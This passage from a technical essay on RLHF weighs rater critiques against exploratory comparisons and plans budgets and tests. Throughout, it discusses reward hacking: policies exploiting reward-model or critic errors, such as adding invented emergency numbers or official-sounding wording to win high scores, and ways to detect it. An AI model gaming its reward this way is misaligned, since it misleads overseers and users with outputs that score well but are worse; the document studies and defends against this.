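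*Cooper* (2025) trained a policy on maths problems against a fixed reward model. Around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, and accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. Stopping the first run just before the collapse would have worked about as well, but someone would have had to see the collapse coming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that even with continual updates, the policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

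### When accuracy stays flat while the policy gets worse

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) describes a policy that deteriorated even though it received fresh labels at every update. Yu trained simulated robots using only comparisons. The robot made eight attempts from the same starting state, and each label recorded which of two attempts went better from a given moment on. The labels came from the simulator's hidden reward.

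Some versions also trained a critic, which in reinforcement learning means a network that estimates how well things will go, not something that writes critiques. A state critic judges only the robot's situation. An action critic also judges what the robot does in it. Final scores after three million steps, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Source of the training signal | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
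| Observed comparisons | 1,481 | 1,881 |
| Observed comparisons, adjusted by a state critic | 2,196 | 2,114 |
| Action critic alone | 798 | 522 |
| Action critic, corrected by observed comparisons | 1,766 | 2,189 |

The policy that relied on the action critic alone learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps. It then got steadily worse, while the critic's accuracy on pairs stayed near 0.67. Yu concludes that the policy exploited the critic's errors about actions, which the accuracy measure didn't capture because the two attempts in a pair were usually in different states.

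A critic could reach that accuracy even if its judgments about actions were no better than chance. If the states alone settled 34% of the pairs and the critic chose at random on the other 66%, it would be right 34% + 33% = 67% of the time. Yu's explanation also fits the last row of the table, where the observed comparisons corrected the critic's errors and the policy didn't deteriorate. The evidence comes from two simulated robots, and the draft gives no direct measurement of the errors about actions.

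A reward model for a language model usually compares outputs for the same prompt, so it wouldn't have exactly this blind spot. But its average accuracy can still hide an exploit. Suppose it overrates notices that contain an invented emergency number, and two of its 1,000 test pairs include such a notice. Getting both pairs wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but a policy can learn to put an invented number in every notice. A team should separately measure accuracy on test pairs drawn from the current policy's highest-scoring outputs, and replace those pairs every round.

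Average error can rank reward models in the wrong order. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on examples designed to fool them. The most heavily trained version had a higher loss on ordinary held-out data than the standard reward model, but an AI judge preferred the policies trained with it, and those policies tended to drift less from the starting model.

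Yu's experiment with a language model as the judge went wrong for a similar reason. The task was to land a spacecraft on the left half of a pad. Before training, the judge chose the left landing over the right one in 98% of test pairs. But after training, the spacecraft crashed in every episode of all five runs. Early in training, nearly all the pairs were two crashes, and the judge's descriptions left out speed and leg contact. Adding those details still left the judge only 53% accurate on nearly equal crashes. The spacecraft then landed in 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when the labels were error-free. The result supports Kaufmann and colleagues' doubts about comparing very bad early outputs.

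### Which errors each type of feedback can reach

A critique such as "The phone number is invented" can identify an exploit directly, but a rater can criticise only what she sees. If 1% of notices contain an invented number, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. At 20%, a sample of ten has an 89% chance, but by then the policy has learned the exploit. Raters who critique the highest-scoring outputs should find it earlier, since an exploit matters only if it earns a high score.

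Critiques written by a model can cover far more outputs than human ones, but they give the policy something else to exploit. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, includes models that write critiques among those prone to overfitting and reward hacking. If a critic praises a notice for sounding official, and its critique feeds into the reward, the policy learns to sound official. More critiques from the same model would repeat the error, so people need to check some of the outputs that the critic praises most.

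Exploratory queries can find outputs that random sampling would miss, but they tend to miss errors that the whole ensemble shares. A team should therefore have people judge some high-scoring outputs whether or not the ensemble's models disagree about them.

The exploration method also affects the risk of reward hacking. Infomax and double Thompson sampling choose which outputs to show a rater, which doesn't by itself raise the policy's reward for writing them. An optimism bonus does raise the reward for uncertain outputs. For example, the algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward and uses the optimal policy for these inflated rewards as the next policy, which therefore moves towards outputs whose scores are least reliable. With weekly batches, the policy could train on the inflated scores for days before raters' judgments correct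 them.

### Optimism for queries and pessimism for training

When the reward for an unfamiliar notice is uncertain, a high estimate is useful for data collection because a rater will judge the notice and correct the estimate. A low estimate is safer if the policy will train on it without another judgment.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) compares two options to illustrate the need for caution. One has a slightly higher estimated reward but much greater uncertainty. Standard RLHF and DPO favour it because they treat the estimate as exact.

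Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both attitudes from one formula. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adjusted reward is

$$\mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

with a plus sign for optimism and a minus sign for pessimism. β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 0.5, three notices might score as follows:

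| Notice | Mean | Standard deviation | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.10 | 1.10 |
| The unfamiliar notice after several favourable judgments | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.19 | 2.01 |

A team could use both columns with the same ensemble. The current policy writes many candidates, and the team uses the optimistic rewards to choose which ones to send to raters and the pessimistic rewards to train the policy. Raters therefore see the unfamiliar notice immediately, but training doesn't favor it until their judgments have reduced the uncertainty. If raters dislike it, its mean reward falls and the policy never learns to write it.

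At β = 0.02, the formula multiplies the variance by 25, so the unfamiliar notice would lose 25 points. Hahami and colleagues allow a separate coefficient for pessimism, which seems necessary at such values. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. The same calculation gives 32% for 20 independent members. When β is small, subtracting the variance can even push a reward below the lowest member's score, with no basis in the ensemble's scores. Hahami and colleagues' full formula avoids this because its result approaches the lowest member's score as β shrinks.

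Their argument is theoretical, and the evidence from iterated training is mixed. Wolf and colleagues trained on the lowest score among the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, this did worse than pooling all the comparisons, but with 160-million-parameter models it came close to pooling by the fourth round. Pessimism also can't correct an error that every reward model in the ensemble shares.

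*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating variance. Its method scores each candidate reward function by how well it fits the comparisons and how much value the best policy could achieve if the function were correct. The method favours functions with higher achievable value when new comparisons will follow (optimism), and a change of sign makes it favour those with lower achievable value when the data are fixed (pessimism). Mei and colleagues report improvements with optimism on an online summarisation task and with pessimism on a fixed dataset of science questions. These were separate experiments, so they don't test optimistic queries and pessimistic training in one run.

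The combination can also leave raters with few promising candidates, because a policy trained pessimistically may rarely write anything unfamiliar. A KL penalty adds to this problem by narrowing the range of outputs the policy explores, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes. The team could train a second policy with an optimism bonus and use it only to generate candidates. That requires more computation, and if the two policies diverge, the team pays for judgments on outputs that the main policy would never produce.

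### Warning signs during a run

These signs could prompt a team to change its mix of feedback:

| Sign | What researchers have tested | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises while held-out judgments level off or fall. | Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues found this with a larger reward model as the judge, and *Cooper* with maths answers. | Pause policy training and collect critiques of the highest-scoring outputs. |
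| Training reward suddenly jumps. | It coincided with the collapse in *Cooper*. | Have people compare outputs from before and after the jump. |
| Outputs get longer. | Researchers have linked length to reward hacking but haven't established it as a reliable alarm. | Compare long and short outputs with the same content. |
| Ensemble disagreement rises on current outputs. | None of these experiments tested it as an alarm. | Move more of the budget to exploratory comparisons. |

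Held-out human judgments provide the most direct evidence of reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting them, along with using adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks that the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, though this is advice rather than an experimental result. The judgments must stay out of the reward model's training data and should cover the current policy's outputs. A gap between the reward model's scores and the human judgments isn't enough to show reward hacking, because random noise makes the reward model overstate progress even while quality is improving. The team should look for human-judged quality that stops improving while the reward model's score keeps rising.

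Average scores can also miss the start of reward hacking. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of scores from the trained reward model with that from the larger one. The gap between them grew again at high KL divergence in every round, including later rounds where the average scores were close. A team with human raters can't make this comparison directly, because people don't score on the reward model's scale, but it can judge the top-scoring outputs as a separate group.

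Output length is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which training a policy only to write longer answers worked about as well as training it on a learned reward model. Longer outputs may therefore mean that the reward model has learned little beyond a preference for length, but they may also contain useful detail. Stable length doesn't rule out reward hacking either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), correcting for length didn't remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

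Rising disagreement among the members of a reward model ensemble suggests that the policy has reached outputs the ensemble can't score reliably, which is where exploratory comparisons are most useful. Falling disagreement is harder to interpret, because the ensemble may have learned more or the policy may have found an error that all the members share. Checking the ensemble's scores against held-out human judgments can distinguish the two.

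None of these experiments used a warning sign to switch between critiques and exploratory queries, so the responses in the table are inferences. The best-supported step is to return to an earlier policy, because Wolf and colleagues' policies rarely recovered from reward hacking. The team can then use critiques to identify the exploit, collect comparisons between outputs with and without it, and retrain the reward model on both old and new judgments. The need for critiques at this stage is another reason to keep some of the critique budget for late in the run.

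## Setting the budget and testing the schedule

To plan when to shift from critiques to exploratory queries, a team has to estimate how much each is worth per hour of rater time. These estimates may only be guesses, but a worked example shows which ones matter most.

### A plan for 1,000 rater hours

All the figures in this plan are assumptions. A team has 1,000 rater hours and uses 200 in each of five rounds. A critique takes ten minutes and a comparison takes two, so each round allows 1,200 critiques or 6,000 comparisons. All the comparisons are exploratory queries. Two minutes is a plausible average, since the annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair.

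The team measures the worth of a critique by the number of comparisons that would improve the reward model equally. It should buy critiques as long as

$$\text{worth of a critique in comparisons} > \frac{\text{minutes per critique}}{\text{minutes per comparison}} = \frac{10}{2} = 5$$

Suppose a critique is worth 40 comparisons at first and its worth halves every round:

| Round | Worth of one critique | Worth of 1,200 critiques | Worth of 6,000 comparisons |
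|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Critiques and comparisons tie in round four, and comparisons are better value in round five. However, the figure of 40 comes from AI critiques attached to human comparisons, so critiques written by raters may start at a much lower value. If a critique is worth 8 comparisons in round one, it is worth only 4 in round two, and the team should switch after one round. Doubling the starting value delays the switch by one round.

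A team that doesn't know the starting worth can compare the totals for each possible switch:

| Rounds of critiques before the switch | Five-round total if a critique starts at 40 | Five-round total if it starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 72,000 | 33,600 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 32,400 |
| 3 | 96,000 | 28,800 |
| 4 | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 93,000 | 18,600 |

Switching after two rounds loses about 6% of the best total in the first case and 4% in the second. Switching after one round would lose 25% if the true starting worth were 40, and switching after three would lose 14% if it were 8. With these numbers, switching after two rounds is a sensible choice for a team that can't tell which case it is in.

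The break-even point can also move during training. By the earlier estimates of rater time, a critique takes as long as 19 comparisons when raters can compare outputs at a glance, but less time than one comparison when they have to check a claim in each output. If raters have to check claims by round five, a critique worth only 2.5 comparisons is still the better use of their time.

The most important assumption is that critiques lose value as the policy improves, regardless of what feedback the team has already collected. They might instead lose value only because earlier critiques have named the common faults. In that case, critiques would keep their full value until the team began collecting them, and three rounds of critiques and two of comparisons would total 96,000 in any order. If their value falls with training, putting the two rounds of comparisons first reduces the total to 33,000.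 The case for putting critiques first depends on which explanation is right, but none of the experiments on switching rules distinguishes between them.

### Why a plan keeps some of each type

A team that applied the break-even rule literally would spend each round entirely on one type of feedback, and would soon be unable to tell whether the other type had become more useful per hour. To find out, it can spend 20 hours on each type, which yields 120 critiques and 600 comparisons. It can then train one copy of the reward model on each batch and check which copy better predicts held-out human judgments.

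Critiques also become less valuable as a round goes on. The hundredth remark about a missing day improves the reward model less than the first, so the last critiques in a round may be worth less than five comparisons even if the average critique is worth more. A few critiques of random outputs can reveal faults that the whole ensemble misses.

Reserving 10% of every round for the less valuable type would lower the best total in the example from 96,000 to 89,100, a loss of about 7%. This modest loss is worth accepting because the reserved feedback makes it possible to correct a bad estimate.

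Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, give some theoretical support for a minimum share. In their setting, two AI models estimate something about each item, such as how polite a message is. A person can say which estimate is closer to the truth or, at a higher price, supply the correct score. The method uses a small set of fully labelled items to predict how precise the final result would be under each way of spending the budget, then chooses the one with the highest predicted precision.

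They show that the team always needs some costly labels, because without them the result can stay wrong however many cheap judgments it collects. The cheap judgments are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price, so the theory guarantees a share of the budget only for the costly labels. The theory also concerns estimating a statistic, such as the relationship between hedging words and politeness. A correct score determines which estimate was closer, whereas a critique of one notice doesn't determine how that notice compares with another.

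Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written example answers and usually comes before RLHF, offers a practical parallel. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided annotation budgets between example answers and comparisons. Training only on comparisons worked poorly for maths, because the untrained model often gave a bare answer and comparisons didn't teach it the required step-by-step format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on example answers first improved results by 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A small amount of one type of data can make the other much more useful, though an example answer shows the model what to write, which a critique may not.

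### How much the exact split matters

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of budget with Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. It gave supervised fine-tuning 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the annotated examples and used the rest for reinforcement learning or DPO. The four tasks were maths, following instructions, summarising and giving helpful answers.

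The researchers looked for all the splits that scored within a chosen percentage of the best one. With a tolerance of 10%, these splits covered 55 to 75% of the possible range on most tasks for models with seven or eight billion parameters. The range of splits within tolerance usually widened with model size, and the researchers describe it as wide even for tolerances between 2 and 10%.

Part of the widening comes from how the researchers define tolerance, as a percentage of each model's best score. A 10% tolerance allows a loss of two points for a small model whose best score is 20, but eight points for a large model whose best score is 80. When they instead allowed every model the same loss in points, the range still widened for Qwen models but narrowed for Llama models on maths.

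A wide range can also mean that training has little effect. On the helpfulness task, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 afterwards, so its starting score was already within about 13% of the best result.

An even split can also be unreliable. In three combinations of model family and task, it came within 5% of the best result only 20 to 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues raised that rate to 90 to 95% by trying all five splits on the smallest model in the family and choosing from those that worked well. Searching with a one-billion-parameter model took about as much computing time as training the eight-billion-parameter model once. A team could test splits between critiques and comparisons in the same way, but small and large policies make different mistakes, so the best time to switch may differ between them.

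A split that scores within 10% of the best can also waste much more than 10% of the budget. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues on summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for supervised fine-tuning worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for it. Once extra data improves a model only slowly, a team may need several times as many labels to recover a few points lost to a poor split.

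These results are only suggestive for critiques and exploratory queries. Both studies varied the share of each type but always put supervised fine-tuning first, so they don't show whether changing the order would matter. They also didn't select comparisons for uncertainty, and most of their runs used comparisons collected in advance, which didn't change as the policy improved. The width of the range also depends on how much of the budget each type of example uses. When Wang and colleagues measured the budget in computing time, a DPO example used twice as much as a fine-tuning example, and only one split came within 10% of the best for the one-billion-parameter Llama model on maths.

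### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

A team also has to decide how many different prompts to use. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on how far a policy's measured performance can differ from its true performance. The part of the bound that comes from sampling n prompts, with K outputs for each, is proportional to

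$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

If every output costs the same, the budget fixes nK, so the second term can't change. The first is smallest when n is as large as possible, which means one output per prompt. With 6,000 outputs, using 1,500 prompts with four outputs each makes the bound 50% larger than using 6,000 prompts with one each.

If a new prompt costs more to process than another output, the best number of outputs per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the cost ratio. A prompt that costs eight times as much as an output would justify four outputs. More outputs are also worthwhile if quality varies more among outputs for one prompt than between prompts.

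The analysis concerns outputs scored by a reward model and gives no rule for human labels, and a comparison needs two outputs for the same prompt. By analogy, though, 6,000 comparisons should usually cover 6,000 different prompts. A team can still generate 16 or 20 candidates per prompt to find an informative pair, because generating them doesn't use rater time. If raters must read a long document before judging anything, asking for several judgments on it may be worthwhile.

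Experiments on related choices give mixed results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward-model test sets containing the same number of comparisons. Test sets with more outputs per prompt better predicted results when a policy picked the best of several samples, but the benefit shrank quickly and was not significant with PPO. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), policies trained with five or 64 outputs per prompt reached similar final performance on maths. Using 64 made better use of each prompt but used computing power less efficiently. A team with few realistic prompts but plenty of computing power may therefore reasonably generate more outputs for each prompt.

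### A direct test of the schedule

The closest existing template is an experiment on when to buy comparisons. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters. They distributed 30,000 prompts over the rounds in three ways:

| Prompts per round | Win rate judged by the reward model that supplied the labels | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
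|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 in each | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

They recommend using more of the feedback budget in the early rounds, since the first updates determine the quality of the outputs that raters see later. But the differences are small, and all the feedback consisted of comparisons.

A separate part of the experiment gives some support to selecting comparisons in later rounds instead of sampling them at random. With random pairs, the policy improved for a round or two and then got worse, while pairs with the smallest implicit margins kept improving it through all three rounds. A small margin can reflect either epistemic uncertainty or a near tie, so this isn't a clean test of exploratory queries.

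Testing the critiques-first schedule requires changing the type of feedback over time while keeping rater hours equal. With the budget from the worked example, the experiment could compare these arms:

| Arm | How it spends 1,000 rater hours |
|---|---|
| Critiques first | Three rounds of critiques, then two of exploratory comparisons |
| Exploration first | Two rounds of exploratory comparisons, then three of critiques |
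| Constant mix | 120 hours of critiques and 80 of exploratory comparisons in every round |
| Random order | Three rounds of critiques and two of exploratory comparisons, shuffled for each run |
| Adaptive choice | An algorithm chooses the type before each batch |

Every arm except adaptive choice spends 600 hours on critiques and 400 on comparisons, so these arms differ only in timing. If the adaptive arm ends up with different totals, the team should also run a constant mix with those totals. Otherwise, the team could credit timing for a gain that came from a better overall split.

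Comparing the first two arms would help show why critiques lose value. If critiques become less useful as the policy improves, putting them first should produce a clearly better policy. If they become less useful only as raters run out of common faults to critique, the two orders should produce about equally good policies. If a constant mix did as well as either order, there would be little reason to devise a switching rule.

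Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* warns that runs of the same method can differ by three or four points, which suggests a standard deviation of around two points. With five runs per arm, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3.5 points. Detecting a gap of 1.4 points, the size of the largest in GPT-4's judgments of the policies trained by Yang and colleagues, would take about 32 runs per arm. Even five runs per arm would need 25,000 rater hours, because every run produces different outputs for people to judge. A team could first use simulated raters to find the most promising arms, then repeat only those arms with human raters.

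Raters should judge the final policies on held-out prompts without knowing which arm produced each output. They will need to make many judgments because people are not always consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same pair twice preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones.

That 68% is consistent with each answer matching the person's settled preference 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With raters like these, a policy whose outputs people really prefer 60% of the time would win only 56% of the judgments. Detecting its lead would take about 540 judgments instead of 200.

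The team should measure reward hacking by comparing the reward model's average score with human verdicts after every round. Yang and colleagues used a similar check, with GPT-4 as the second judge. The team should also compare arms at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Otherwise, an arm might look safer only because its policy changed less.

### Confounds in the test

If skilled writers provide the critiques and less experienced workers provide the comparisons, the test may measure the difference between the two groups rather than between the two types of feedback. The team should assign raters to arms at random and have the same people give both types. All arms should run at the same time, because raters improve with practice.

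Prompts are harder to equalise. All arms can draw from the same pool in each round, but 1,200 critiques cover at most 1,200 prompts, while 6,000 comparisons can cover 6,000. Comparisons could therefore do better because they train the reward model on more prompts. An extra arm that collects five comparisons on each of 1,200 prompts would show how much of the benefit comes from this wider coverage. The team also needs controls in which people critique uncertain outputs and compare random ones, to separate the effect of the feedback type from the effect of how the items were chosen.

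Critiques from a stronger AI model can teach the policy things it couldn't have learned from human raters, as may have happened in the maths experiments by Huang and colleagues. This confound is hard to avoid with simulated raters, because a language model has to write the critiques. Using the same large model for the comparisons makes the test fairer, but a one-bit answer still can't convey a method for solving a maths problem. A critic no more capable than the policy would transfer less knowledge, but its critiques might be too poor to represent those of a good human rater. The final test therefore needs critiques that people write without AI help, even if simulations have already ruled out some schedules.
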